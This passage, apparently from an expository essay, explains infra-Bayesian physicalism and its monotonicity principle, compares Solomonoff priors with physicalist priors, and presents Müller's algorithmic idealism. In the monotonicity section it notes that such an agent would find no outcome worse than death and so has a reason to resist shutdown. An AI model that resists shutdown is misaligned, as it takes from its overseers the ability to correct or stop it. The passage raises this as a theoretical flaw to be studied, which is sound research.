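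The agent also judges every policy by its worst case. Suppose it assigns a loss of 5 if a certain program runs and 2 if it doesn't. A policy that runs the program has a loss of 5. A policy that doesn't run it also has a worst-case loss of 5, because the program might be running anyway. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two policies, and its dislike of the program never affects what it does. If the losses were swapped, the first policy would have a loss of 2 and the second a worst-case loss of 5, so a preference for the program to run does affect the agent's choices.

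The same reasoning applies to an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room, which it hates, and being in a green room, which it likes. Because extra programs might always be running, the loss for each case becomes the highest loss of any case in which the world runs at least the same programs.

| Experiences the world runs | Loss the designer wrote | Loss that guides the agent |
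|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 9 |
| Red room only | 9 | 9 |
| Green room only | 1 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

The designer wanted the agent to prefer no experience to the red room, but the agent treats the two as equally bad. It also has no reason to prevent the red-room experience when the green-room one is already running. Whatever numbers the designer writes, the agent ranks "neither" no higher than any other outcome and "both" no lower.

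For a selfish agent, this means that no outcome is worse than death, so it has a reason to resist being shut down. It also can't regard an additional copy of itself as bad, even if the copy suffers. An agent that cares about the world in general can't regard any outcome as worse than the destruction of everything it values, and has no reason to object to the creation of another, disconnected world, however horrible.

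Kosoy traces the principle to the fact that any description of the world may leave out detail. The agent might describe the world in terms of quantum fields, but something below that level could encode "lots of suffering humans". A finer description may reveal more programs, and the agent can never be sure it has the finest one.

### Replies and a wider objection

Kosoy and Appel suggested several responses. Humans think some lives are worse than none, but this may be because they are not perfect physicalists, since it took them centuries to stop treating their own minds as special. An agent may also never be certain that death is the end, so it can rank death above the worst outcome. The theory might also be wrong, or people might have to accept its odd consequences. Kosoy later added that a finite universe has room for only so many programs, so running a bad one takes up space that a good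 one could use. This gives the agent an indirect reason to avoid creating suffering, but no reason to stop it when there is nothing better to run instead.

They also suggested that an AI with a user's goals, adjusted in this way, would usually act as the user wanted. It would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, or if it created several separate worlds, some good and some bad. They expected such choices to be rare but thought the question needed more careful analysis.

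The post *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the problem goes beyond physicalism. It assumes that the badness of torturing identical copies of a person grows more slowly than their number. In its example, an infra-Bayesian agent can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about places it hasn't examined, such as the insides of quarks, so it assumes that they already contain a vast number of copies of this torture and none of the ice cream. If badness grows with the square root of the number of copies, and there are already a trillion of them, one more adds about 0.0000005 of the badness of the first. The agent therefore accepts the deal even if the ice cream is worth only a thousandth of that first torture.

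Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows any computation to be running somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism allows this because doing so makes hypotheses behave well when the agent moves to a finer description. Kosoy conjectured that this matters for learning, but didn't know whether it was necessary. The reply narrows the objection but doesn't remove it, because the theory does make that assumption.

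Another commenter objected to worst-case reasoning itself. Random changes to a city or a human body nearly always make things worse, so pessimism about them is sensible. But random meteorites falling on an old minefield would set off some of the mines and make it safer. The commenter proposed setting the value of a completely randomized environment at zero and having the agent assume that things drift towards zero. The agent would then expect chance to damage good situations and improve terrible ones.

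### The non-monotonic version

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which credits Kosoy with all the mathematics, removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. It calls the original transform "liberal" and introduces a "conservative" one. The conservative transform starts with the contributions in Br(Θ) whose sets α are as large as possible, so the world runs no more computations than the hypothesis requires. It then adds whatever those contributions turn into under the substitution test, and fills in the mixtures and lower weights so that the result is again a valid set of contributions.

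In the one-lamp example, if the lamp tracks the program's output, both transforms imply that the program is running. If the lamp is independent of the output, the liberal transform allows both answers, but the conservative one allows only "not running". The agent can now be sure that a program isn't running, so it can prefer that outcome. In the table of rooms, the designer's numbers can stay unchanged. The revision also lets a selfish agent with several copies care about all of them, whereas the original version considered only the best-off copy.

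The revised theory defines valid hypotheses directly, as sets of contributions over pairs (γ, α). The main rule is that an agent can't be confident of a program's output unless the world runs the program. For example, if there are three lists and a hypothesis allows list 1 to be correct when α contains all three, it must also allow lists 2 and 3 to be correct. So if one program runs only when a second program outputs 0, the world must be running the second program at least in part. Mixtures of valid hypotheses are also valid, and the conservative transform can produce every valid hypothesis.

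However, under the conservative transform, learning something can bring back a possibility that the agent had excluded, which never happens under the liberal one. The revision gives a counterexample with two lists and a single physical state. An agent that knows nothing concludes that the physical world has no connection with the program, so the program isn't running. If it then learns that list 1 is correct, it concludes that the program is running. Kosoy and Appel designed the original transform to prevent this. Kosoy also thinks that even in the new version, an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't.

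Kosoy has since renamed the theory "formal computational realism". The new name suits it better because, in this theory, a description of physics has meaning only in combination with beliefs about what programs output.

### What remains unproved

Kosoy and Appel proved no general bounds on how much an agent loses while it learns, whereas a bound on the total error of Solomonoff induction has been known since 1978. Kosoy told Filan that the definitions should support some simple bounds. If an experiment incurs no loss and reveals which universe the agent is in, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest remaining hole. Proving a bound would require a definition of regret (the extra loss from not knowing the truth in advance) that suits physicalist agents.

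The prior is also unfinished. Kosoy wants it to favour simple hypotheses and has suggested adapting the Solomonoff prior by replacing ordinary programs with programs that can query an oracle, whose answers would supply the Knightian uncertainty. But the 2021 work didn't define such a prior, so it gives no way to calculate how much more probable one lamp world is than another. It also isn't known whether the bridge transform is the only reasonable one. One proposal in the revision is to list the properties that any such transform should have and prove that only one transform has them all.

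Kosoy regards quantum mechanics as a good test of the theory. An observable is a quantity one can measure, such as position or momentum, and the Born rule gives the probability of each result. Physicists can't measure some pairs of observables together. In Kosoy's proposal, the universe measures all observables. The Born rule fixes the probabilities for each one separately, and there is complete Knightian uncertainty about how they are correlated. Kosoy believed this would reproduce the usual predictions but had worked out the details only for simple cases. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops the proposal with examples and theorems, though it calls the framework "somewhat tentative".

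Kosoy has also sketched what learning could mean for such an agent. In general, an agent can't safely learn about the physical universe by trial and error, because a single mistake may be irreversible. The sketch therefore has a training phase in which a learner runs computations on a simulator and receives no observations from outside. During this phase the agent learns about mathematics, including what its own prior implies about the physical world. The learner then writes a program for a controller, which interacts with the real world. The sketch leaves out side effects of the computations themselves, so the suffering of a person simulated during training would not count as a loss.

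## Do the two kinds of prior make different predictions?

In the long run, a Solomonoff prior and a physicalist prior usually predict an agent's observations about equally well. Their predictions can still differ early on, or about an event that happens only once. They can also differ forever if one prior excludes the process that produces the data. How much they differ depends largely on which worlds and observation maps the designer allows.

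### Why the Solomonoff prior can keep up

To compare the two, we turn the physicalist prior into a prior over observation streams. Let Q(u) be the probability of world u. Let S(x | u) be the probability, according to the observation map, that an agent in that world receives a stream beginning with x. Hutter combines them by adding up over worlds:

P(x) = Σ Q(u) × S(x | u), summed over all worlds u

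Suppose that a program can approximate P from below. Then P is one of the semimeasures that M averages, and its weight in that average is 2^(-K(P)). All the other terms are zero or more, so M(x) is at least as large as this one term:

M(x) ≥ 2^(-K(P)) × P(x)

This is the whole proof, apart from a constant factor that depends on the universal machine. The hard part comes earlier, when one has to show that a program can approximate the average from below and that the average is equivalent to M, as Hutter (2005) explains in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*. The weights needn't be powers of 2. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines the average for a much wider choice of positive weights, and for a weight of w, log₂(1/w) replaces K(P).

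A predictor's log loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the data, so the inequality means that M's total loss exceeds P's by at most K(P) bits. This holds for every string, whatever produced it. Rathmanner and Hutter apply the same reasoning to a coin with an uncomputable bias. No hypothesis in M has exactly that bias, but Laplace's rule is a short program that learns it, so M learns it too.

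K(P) is the length of a recipe for the whole physicalist prior, not of the laws of the true world. The recipe can be short, such as "run every pair of a world and a map, and weight each pair by 2 to the power of minus its total length". Some physicalist priors need a much longer one. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent looks for its own source code in each world, so a recipe for its predictions has to include that code. Kosoy and Appel conclude that a highly intelligent agent with a Solomonoff prior would need a lot of data before it reasoned like a physicalist. They add that the reverse is also true, because translating an ordinary agent-and-environment hypothesis into their theory requires the source code.

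### The converse

The argument also works in the other direction if the physicalist prior includes worlds that do nothing but print. For each program, suppose there is a world consisting of a tape with the program's output on it, and a map that copies the tape to the agent's input. If this description is c bits longer than the program itself, then

P(x) ≥ 2^(-c) × M(x)

Hutter's prior over pairs of worlds and maps meets this condition, because in his scheme any program can be a world and the map can be a simple copy. If K(P) is 1,000 bits and c is 50, M's loss on any stream is at most 1,000 bits above P's, and P's loss is at most 50 bits above M's.

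Such a prior is itself a Solomonoff prior. We can split P into 2^(-c) × M and a remainder. If a program can approximate the remainder from below, then P is a weighted average of all the semimeasures in M, with some of the weights increased. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) calls this kind of average a "universal mixture". According to *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015), every universal mixture equals the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine. For prediction, then, choosing this physicalist prior amounts to choosing a different universal machine.

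These results support the view that, after many observations, the two kinds of prior differ only in what they let an agent value. If a physicalist prior meets both conditions, it will never learn a computable pattern in the observations that M fails to learn, so a designer has no reason to prefer it for long-run accuracy. *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017) makes a similar point about physics itself. Wherever a physical theory gives a definite probability for the next observation, Solomonoff induction will agree with it, at least after many observations. With fewer observations, the two priors can make different predictions, because a fixed number of bits can still make a large difference.

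### What 1,000 bits allow

Suppose K(P) is 1,000 bits and P loses 0.2 bits on each binary observation. After a million observations, P has lost 200,000 bits and M has lost at most 201,000, or half a per cent more. After the first thousand, P has lost 200 bits and M might have lost as many as 1,200. Guessing with a fair coin would have lost 1,000, so the bound doesn't guarantee here that M does better than chance.

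M could use up the 1,000 bits in many ways, even if P predicts every observation almost perfectly:

| Number of bad predictions | Probability M gives the correct observation each time |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1/2 |
| 50 | about one in a million |
| 1 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ |

A defender can reply that 1,000 bits is very little data. The webcam in Arbital's example delivers about 66 million bits in every frame, so a robot could make up the difference before the second frame. This reply works when the data help distinguish the hypotheses, but not when two hypotheses have made the same predictions so far and are about to differ for the first time.

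A commenter on the online post *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction* compares two hypotheses, the laws of physics and the same laws with a 10 per cent increase in the gravitational constant tomorrow. The first is shorter in every language in common use, but the second is shorter in infinitely many other languages. Both fit everything anyone has seen so far, so the prediction for tomorrow depends entirely on the prior, which expresses what Sterkenburg calls "inductive assumptions".

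Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, provide the best reply to this worry. They prove that if the data so far are x and the true distribution is μ, the expected sum of M's future squared errors is, up to a constant, at most

(K(μ | x) + K(length of x)) × ln 2

K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest description of μ for someone who already has x. If x contains enough information to work out the laws, this term is close to zero, so M's 1,000-bit handicap isn't permanent. The other term is usually small too. Specifying the length of a record of a trillion observations takes about 40 bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. But even 40 bits would allow one prediction in which M gave the truth a probability of one in a trillion. Chernov and colleagues acknowledge that M's universality rules out useful guarantees about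 any particular time step.

An agent that acts can also lose a lot of reward even when its prediction loss is small. Kosoy and Appel describe a game in which the agent gets a reward only if it enters the right password. Suppose the password is 20 bits long, one agent knows it, and another considers all 1,048,576 possibilities equally likely. The second agent's total prediction loss is exactly 20 bits, however many tries it needs, because it nearly always predicts that a password will fail and is nearly always right. But it may have to try a million passwords to get the reward.

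The bound also covers only the observations that the agent receives. As with a dogmatic prior, an agent that uses M may be so sure there is a dangerous drop behind a door that it never opens the door. If P gives a high probability to a corridor there, the two priors will always give different predictions about what is behind the door, and M's mistake will never add to its measured prediction error.

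### The covered camera

Some events are simple to describe in terms of observations but complicated to describe in terms of physics. Kosoy and Appel's example is a towel thrown over a robot's camera. One hypothesis is that the world behaves normally until all the pixels go black, and then everything changes. "All the pixels are black" is a very short condition in the language of observations. Stating the same hypothesis in the language of physics requires a law that changes the universe when light stops reaching one particular sensor, and a description of that sensor in terms of particles or fields.

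The figures below are invented, since nobody has calculated the real ones.

| Language | Extra bits for "after black, everything changes" | Weight compared with "nothing special happens" |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 30 | about one in a billion |
| Physics | 400 | about one in 10¹²⁰ |

The two hypotheses make identical predictions until the camera first goes black, so no earlier data can change these ratios. Kosoy and Appel think an agent like AIXI would therefore be very unsure what happens after the towel lands, although a towel on a camera shouldn't affect the laws of physics.

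A one-in-a-billion chance of strange events would change few decisions, so the argument becomes serious only if the extra description is much shorter. A commenter on *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction* suggests that fewer than ten bits might be enough to add a sudden change at some distant time, which would give each such "doomsday" a probability of more than 1/1024. There are also many possible triggers, such as an all-white frame or a frame that repeats exactly, and their probabilities add up.

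A defender would reply that the robot learns from experience. The lights go out at night and come on again in the morning, and each harmless blackout refutes the hypothesis that this blackout would change everything. A hypothesis that puts the change at a later blackout has to specify which one. After a thousand blackouts, that takes about ten bits for a typical number, which makes the hypothesis about a thousand times less probable. The robot can also learn that a towel is another thing that can block a camera's view of a room. A physicalist robot should have some doubts too, because a black image might mean that the camera is broken.

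The argument also depends on which observation maps the physicalist allows. If the map can be any program, the physicalist can keep the same laws of physics and change the map to "report what the sensor detects until all the pixels are black, then report something else". This takes about 30 extra bits, as it does for M. The figure of 400 bits applies only if the designer limits maps to reading physical states, or replaces the map with the agent's source code as Kosoy and Appel do. The covered camera is therefore an argument for restricting or removing the map, since a physicalist prior with unrestricted maps has the same problem as the Solomonoff prior.

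### Theories of the agent's own origin

People use their own existence as evidence. The theory of evolution explains how humans came to exist, and this counts in its favour. The theory also makes useful predictions, for example that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. Kosoy and Appel argue that an agent with only phenomenalist hypotheses can't use its own existence as evidence, because it takes that existence for granted.

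Suppose a robot has just been switched on in the dark and is considering two worlds. One contains a robot factory and takes 150 bits to describe. The other contains only drifting dust and takes 100 bits. The probability that a robot running this software exists is 1/2 in the factory world and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ in the dust world, where it would have to form by chance.

| | Factory world | Dust world |
|---|---|---|
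| Weight from description length | 2⁻¹⁵⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Probability that the robot exists | 2⁻¹ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Product | 2⁻¹⁵¹ | 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰ |

Before it has seen anything, a physicalist robot that counts its existence as evidence is almost certain that it came from a factory, so it can expect to find engineers, spare parts and other robots. A phenomenalist prior doesn't count the agent's existence as evidence. A program in M can simulate the dust world and attach an observation map to any clump of dust, even one that couldn't think. Kosoy and Appel point out that a map for a clump of dust may be no longer than a map for a computer, so the agent initially treats the two as about equally plausible places to find itself.

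The calculation assumes the dust world is limited in size. If it were infinite, the robot would almost certainly form somewhere, so the robot's existence would no longer be evidence against the dust world, which would be about 2⁵¹ times as probable as the factory. Infra-Bayesian physicalism deals with this partly through the agent's decisions. In a world where every possible history of the agent occurs whatever policy it chooses, the choice usually makes little difference to the loss, so that world has little influence on the choice.

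The defender's main reply is that the robot's observations contain evidence of its origins. Once the robot switches on its camera, it sees an orderly room, and the dust hypothesis fails within a frame or so. Later it may find a serial number on its arm or read a book about robots. A Solomonoff prior can use all of this as ordinary data. The designer could even make the robot's source code its first observation. The code would be long and structured, so a program that simulated the people who wrote it might compress it well. Kosoy and Appel similarly suggest measuring description lengths relative to the agent's own source code, which they think might make the two kinds of prior roughly equivalent for selfish agents. The physicalist prior's advantage is therefore greatest before the agent has learned much about itself.

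### The cost of the observation map

A program in M that predicts a camera's output by simulating the universe needs code to locate the camera and read it. Kosoy and Appel think this code is probably longer than the laws of physics, so most of what the agent has to learn concerns its own position. Hutter thinks the length added by specifying a location is tiny compared with what a better theory gains in predictive power, but his figures don't include the code for reading a camera.

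This penalty affects predictions, but it doesn't by itself separate physicalist priors from M, because a physicalist prior with a map includes it too. *what does solomonoff induction say about brain duplication*, an online discussion, describes two cameras that have recorded exactly the same data and are about to record different things. If the two are equally easy to specify, M gives them roughly equal probability. If a gigantic iron arrow points at one of them, that camera may be easier to specify. A saving of five bits would make it 32 times as probable as the other, so the agent would be 97 per cent sure that it was about to see what that camera sees.

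It is odd for an arrow that neither camera can see to have this effect. The arrow doesn't have it in infra-Bayesian physicalism, because the agent runs on both records and chooses a policy for both. A defender of M can reply that the first frame in which the cameras differ settles the question, and that any reasoner who wants a single probability needs some rule for dividing it between the two. Kosoy and Appel also worry that agents in some hypothetical universe could exploit the penalty on longer maps. These agents could simulate a robot's surroundings in a way that needs only a short map, and so persuade the robot that it lives in their simulation.

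### When the difference never ends

Both halves of the equivalence argument have conditions. The converse fails if the designer leaves out worlds that M includes. Suppose that every world in a physicalist prior obeys Newton's laws exactly. As Hutter notes, Einstein's theory predicts more digits of the planets' positions correctly than Newton's does. An agent with the Newtonian prior would always get those digits wrong, while an agent using M would learn the better theory after a limited loss.

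The converse may still hold under less severe restrictions. For example, a designer might allow only one set of laws but any computable initial state. If those laws allow someone to build a computer with unlimited memory, then for every program there is a world in which such a computer runs it and feeds the output to the agent's sensor. The physicalist prior still dominates M, though c now has to include a description of the computer and its wiring.

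A designer can also repair a restricted prior by mixing in a little of M. With a weight of 0.999 on the physicalist prior and 0.001 on M, the mixture's loss is at most 0.0015 bits above the physicalist prior's and at most 10 bits above M's. The agent can then recover if none of its physical worlds is right, but it will be relying on hypotheses that predict its sensor readings and contain no information about lamp B.

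The first half of the argument fails if no program can approximate P from below. Suppose one of the physicalist's worlds contains a device that goes through a list of all programs and reports whether each halts. No computer can produce all of these answers. A physicalist prior that includes the device can predict them all, but M's total loss on them grows without limit.

M's total loss grows very slowly, however. Anyone who knows how many of the first million programs halt can work out which ones do by running them all until that many have stopped. That number is at most a million, so it takes about 20 bits to write down. M's total loss over the first million answers is therefore at most a few dozen bits plus a constant, and its mistakes become rarer and rarer.

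Commenters on *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction* propose giving the Solomonoff prior's universal machine the same kind of device, which would restore the match with that physicalist prior. But no such upgrade can cover every case. Hutter proves that even among priors that a program can approach only through successive guesses, none dominates all the others. This matters in practice only if nature contains uncomputable processes, and nobody has found evidence of any.

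The table compares a physicalist prior with M in each of these cases.

| Case | Do the predictions differ? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor on lamp A, when lamp B is behind the wall | No | Both lamp worlds give every reading the same probability |
| The physicalist prior includes printing worlds, and M uses a suitably chosen universal machine | No | The two priors are equal |
| The same physicalist prior, but M uses another machine and the data have a computable source | For a while | Neither prior's total loss can exceed the other's by more than a constant |
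| A towel covers the camera, and maps can only read physical states | For a while | Harmless blackouts gradually refute the strange hypotheses |
| The robot wonders where it came from | For a while | Later observations contain traces of its origin |
| Two cameras have identical records, and the physicalist uses source code instead of a map | For a while | The first frame that differs shows which record the agent has |
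| The gravitational constant may change tomorrow, and the priors use different languages | Until tomorrow | All earlier data fit both hypotheses |
| The agent never opens a certain door | For good | It never receives the data that would settle the matter |
| The physicalist allows only Newtonian worlds | For good | M can learn a better theory, and the physicalist prior gives it zero probability |
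| A device reports which programs halt | For good, but more and more rarely | M has no hypothesis that predicts all the answers |

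## The case for taking experience as fundamental: algorithmic idealism

Markus Müller, a physicist at the Institute for Quantum Optics and Quantum Information in Vienna, treats the Solomonoff prior as a law of nature, whereas most people who use it treat it as a way to make predictions about an independent world. In algorithmic idealism, the theory he has developed since 2017, an observer's present state determines the chances of what the observer will experience next, with no external world producing those experiences. Müller then tries to prove that observers will still seem to live in a shared world with simple laws.

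### A question that physics leaves open

*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2025) begins with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan their brain and simulate it. The patient asks whether they will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor, a physicalist, replies that there is a human being now and a computer running a program later, and nothing more to know. No experiment could settle the question, because the simulated person will report having woken up whether the patient survived or a copy with the patient's memories took their place.

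The same problem arises if a machine makes many copies of a person and each copy then sees something different. Physics describes every copy, but it doesn't give a probability that the person will have one copy's experiences rather than another's. A physicalist can say that the question is vague, like asking whether viruses are alive. Müller finds this unsatisfying, because a person who agrees to the procedure will experience some outcome and would like to know what to expect. The proposed solution is to assume that induction, which works in ordinary cases, also works in these.

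### Two postulates and the bit model

The theory has two postulates, which McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, state in their latest form:

1. **Self states.** There is a countably infinite set of self states, the patterns that one can be at a given moment. A person's self state determines everything there is to say about them at that moment, including their subjective past and future.
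2. **State transition.** Someone in self state x will be in another self state y next. Which one is a matter of chance, and the probability of each y is the one that a universal method of induction would give it.

A person's self state includes all their experiences and memories, conscious or not. It doesn't include the craters on the far side of the Moon, unless the person has seen a photograph of them. Müller claims that "You are an unembedded pattern." Many philosophers would agree that a mind is a pattern, but they usually mean one in a particular brain at a particular place. For Müller, several brains or computers may contain the pattern, but the person is not any one of them, just as the number five is not the fingers of one particular hand.

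The bit model is the simplest mathematical version of the theory. A self state is a finite string of bits, and each step adds one more. The chance that the next bit is b comes from the normalised Solomonoff prior:

P(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

In the toy machine with four programs, the probability that the next reading is 1 after the readings 0, 1, 0 was 5/7. For a reasoner using Solomonoff induction, this is a prediction about a sensor, but in the bit model it would be the actual chance that an observer in state 010 turns into one in state 0101.

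The theory in *Law without law* (Müller 2019) doesn't single out a universal machine. Its predictions are only those that hold for every universal machine, provided one picks a machine and keeps it. Müller compares this to the arrival of quantum theory, when physicists accepted that nature doesn't fix the outcome of every measurement. In the bit model, nature doesn't fix the exact probabilities either. This is consistent, but a suitable choice of machine can give the next bit almost any probability, so the theory makes firm predictions only about long runs and states that contain a great deal of information.

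The bit model also does not allow forgetting, because a self state can only grow. Müller considers this unrealistic and is looking for a version in which memories can disappear.

### How a world emerges

The main theorem concerns any computable probability distribution μ over streams of bits. For example, μ might give the probabilities of everything that a camera in some simulated world could record. The theorem states that, with probability at least 2^(-K(μ)), the observer's chances converge to those of μ:

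P(b | x₁…xₙ) − μ(b | x₁…xₙ) → 0 as n → ∞

The proof starts from Solomonoff's theorem, by which P's predictions converge to μ's on a set of streams that has probability 1 under μ. By dominance, P gives any set of streams at least 2^(-K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it, so P gives this set a probability of at least 2^(-K(μ)). If μ has a 10-bit description, the observer has at least a 1/1024 chance of ending up with experiences that follow μ.

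Müller then identifies the external world with the computation that generates μ. An observer can predict what comes next by modelling this computation, including parts that never appear in the output. A falling brick, for instance, can be part of the computation and explain the pain in the observer's foot a moment later. The computation starts in a simple state and grows more complicated, so an observer who reasons backwards will arrive at something like the Big Bang. Müller doesn't think any machine has to run the computation, since it exists as a piece of mathematics.

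The theorem proves less than this picture suggests. If the laws of physics take 160,000 bits, as in Hutter's rough estimate, the guaranteed chance of coming to see our world is only 2^(-160,000). This chance is much higher for streams with very simple rules, such as endless zeros or fair coin tosses, than for anything like physics. Müller also doesn't know whether an observer's chances converge to some computable distribution with probability 1.

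A defender can reply that hardly any bit strings describe something we would call an observer, and that a person should start from their present self state, which already contains a lifetime of evidence for the laws of physics. This is a good reason to expect the sun to rise tomorrow, but a weaker explanation of why anyone has such a self state, which is one of the things Müller set out to explain.

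### Whether other people see the same world

Algorithmic idealism is a theory about one observer's experiences, but it can also describe other observers. Suppose Alice's experiences have come to follow the laws of a simple world that contains her friend Bob. Alice can use those laws to work out how the information in Bob's brain will probably change. The probabilities she calculates are Bob's third-person chances. But Bob's brain also encodes a self state, and the second postulate gives that state its own chances of what comes next, which are Bob's first-person chances.

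To a physicalist, Bob's first-person and third-person chances are obviously the same, but Müller has to prove that they match. Alice's world is computable, so Bob's third-person chances are too, and Solomonoff's theorem applies to them. As Bob's record grows, his first-person chances converge to his third-person ones, with probability 1 according to Alice's world. So if Alice is almost certain to see Bob watch the sunrise, Bob is almost certain to see it himself.

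The proof assumes that Bob's record grows forever and that he forgets nothing, and the match is reliable only once the record is long. If Bob's state is much simpler than the laws of Alice's world together with his location in it, his state doesn't contain enough information to infer that world. Müller argues, without a full proof, that the two sets of chances will then usually differ. He first called the Bob Alice sees in such a case a "probabilistic zombie", but later changed the term to "probabilistic changeling", because nothing in the theory implies that this Bob is less conscious than anyone else.

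Müller imagines Charlie, a person simulated on a desktop computer. The computer's owner suddenly puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house. Anyone watching the screen can be nearly certain that Charlie is about to be astonished. But Charlie's self state contains no sign of a rabbit, so her first-person chances still favour an ordinary day. The astonished figure on the screen is therefore probably not a continuation of Charlie's first-person experience.

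Death has a similar effect. If a meteorite has a 99 per cent chance of killing Bob, Alice will probably see him die. But in the bit model every self state has a successor, so Bob can't experience an end. Müller suspects that Bob survives with all his memories only because the model leaves out forgetting, but can't yet say what would happen instead.

### Boltzmann brains

Boltzmann brains are observers that form by chance in a large enough universe. They can have false memories of a whole life on Earth. Some models of the universe predict vastly more of them than of ordinary brains.

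This is awkward for a physicalist who counts copies. Under Adam Elga's principle of indifference, an observer should assign equal probability to being any of the observers in the same local state. If 10⁹⁰ Boltzmann brains and one ordinary person are in that state, the person should be practically certain of being a Boltzmann brain. But if they are one, their memories of studying physics are false, and they have no reason to believe the cosmology that led them to this conclusion. The physicist Sean Carroll calls this "cognitive instability", and some cosmologists treat it as a reason to reject any model with too many Boltzmann brains. A physicalist can also reject the principle of indifference, since physics predicts how many brains there are but not what any of them should believe.

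Müller thinks it makes no sense to ask which of the brains one is. A person can still ask whether their next experiences will be ordinary or will be the heat and chaos around a Boltzmann brain. The answer depends on which programs best account for their self state. The figures below are invented, and assume that Bob's record is 50,000 bits long, that the laws of his universe and his place on a planet take 1,000 bits, and that the accidents of his life take another 9,000.

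| What the program does | Length of program | Extra bits to get Bob's exact record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bob on his planet | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Reads brains that formed by chance, wherever a simple search finds them | 1,000 | 50,000 | 51,000 |
| Searches for a chance copy of Bob's exact state | 10,050 | 0 | 10,050 |

The simple search is very unlikely to produce Bob's record. The search for an exact copy is certain to produce it, but Müller points out that the program must contain a complete description of Bob's state. With these figures, the planet is 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as probable as its nearest rival. The number of Boltzmann brains makes no difference. A program that picks out one of 10⁹⁰ copies needs an address of about 299 bits, which divides its weight by about 10⁹⁰, so the total weight of all the copies is about the same as that of one program without an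 address.

This is what putting induction before counting means, and it implies that cosmologists can't reject a model just because it contains many Boltzmann brains. But the margin is narrower than the argument first suggests, because the third program can describe Bob's state by simulating his life on the planet. It then needs only enough extra bits to specify when to stop and look for a chance copy. In this way it resembles the hypothesis that everything changes once the camera goes black. Fifty bits is a guess, and the true figure depends on the universal machine.

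### McQueen's objections and Müller's replies

In July 2026, Müller and Kelvin McQueen, a philosopher at Chapman University who believes in an external physical world, published an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. They agreed beforehand that it would succeed if it produced substantial new insights, either because McQueen accepted a new and non-obvious answer to an objection or because Müller accepted that the theory needed new ideas or revisions.

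McQueen's first objection is that it isn't clear what the probabilities P(y | x) are probabilities of. They seem to be the chances that a self will move from state x to state y, so the theory needs an account of selves. McQueen considers two accounts, both from the philosopher Derek Parfit, and argues that neither works.

On the Ego Theory, selves are fundamental, and each one jumps between self states like a soul. There would then be a definite number of selves, but Müller's answer to the Boltzmann brain problem depends on there being no such number. A relative's self could also jump into a Boltzmann brain during a conversation, leaving nobody to talk to. And if surgeons put the two halves of a person's brain into two new bodies, the self would go to one of them, with a chance of about 1/2 for each, and the other would have no self.

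On the Bundle Theory, a self is just a series of connected states. McQueen argues that the connection comes from continuity in space and time, which bit strings don't have. Similarity between states isn't enough, because a reader's present state has many similar successors, such as states in which they read the next sentence, reread this one or throw the paper away. A self also can't be whatever follows the most probable path, because then nobody could have an improbable experience, and the two halves of the divided brain are equally probable, so neither is the most probable.

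Müller replies that the theory needs only self states and has no fundamental selves. It takes "What will happen to me next?" as a basic question, and its probabilities describe what a person who knew their full state should expect. Physicists likewise use the probabilities of quantum theory without agreeing on what those probabilities mean. Suppose someone copies Alice, shows the two copies different things, copies each of them again, and so on for n rounds. All 2ⁿ people at the end are equally conscious and remember being Alice. She had a definite chance of becoming each of them, but there is no fact in the world about which one she became. Some will have had experiences so improbable that they reject the theory, and Müller compares them to a lottery winner who can't believe that winning is unlikely.

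The comparison is only partly convincing. Anyone can check a lottery's odds by counting tickets, but Müller's chances needn't match the proportions of the copies. Most of the copies could therefore be ones Alice was unlikely to become. We can't say that she probably won't be one of them without knowing what it is for her to become one copy rather than another, which was McQueen's question. Quantum probabilities also have the support of experiments that anyone can repeat. McQueen and Müller agree that private chances lack this support and that their interpretation needs more work.

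The second objection concerns Boltzmann brains. Müller had used the example of an insect crawling over the edge of a table. Its nervous system may contain signs of the edge even if the insect isn't aware of them, so its self state can make a fall probable. McQueen argues that the outer layers of a Boltzmann brain might similarly contain signs of the chaos around it. Its disintegration would then be predictable from its self state, and so no longer improbable. Müller could define the state to exclude these signs, but McQueen thinks this would be ad hoc.

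Müller answers that when a system's entropy is as high as possible, its parts carry almost no information about one another. Nearly all Boltzmann brains have the highest entropy they can have while still containing the right self state, so neither the conscious nor the unconscious part of that state carries much information about the surroundings. The next bits from outside are noise that no program can compress, and their probability given x is very small.

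This deals with typical Boltzmann brains, but McQueen had also raised the more general difficulty that people are aware of only part of their self state. The second postulate gives the chances of what follows from the whole state, and there is no rule yet for guessing the whole state from the part a person is aware of. The two recorded this as a second open problem.

They judged the collaboration a success, although neither objection led Müller to change a postulate. It also cleared up the misunderstanding that the theory predicts boring lives in which nothing unexpected happens. Even a simple deterministic rule can produce surprising behaviour, and a person who knows only part of their state can be surprised by an event that the whole state made probable.

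### Choosing a prior and deciding what exists

Müller says algorithmic idealism is more than advice on how to predict. If it were only advice, the physical world would still determine what happens to an agent. A designer can therefore use the Solomonoff prior while rejecting the theory. Accepting the theory gives a designer no reason to avoid physical models, because an observer in an emergent world predicts well by modelling that world. Müller thinks it would be a very bad idea to replace ordinary physics with direct calculations of algorithmic probability.

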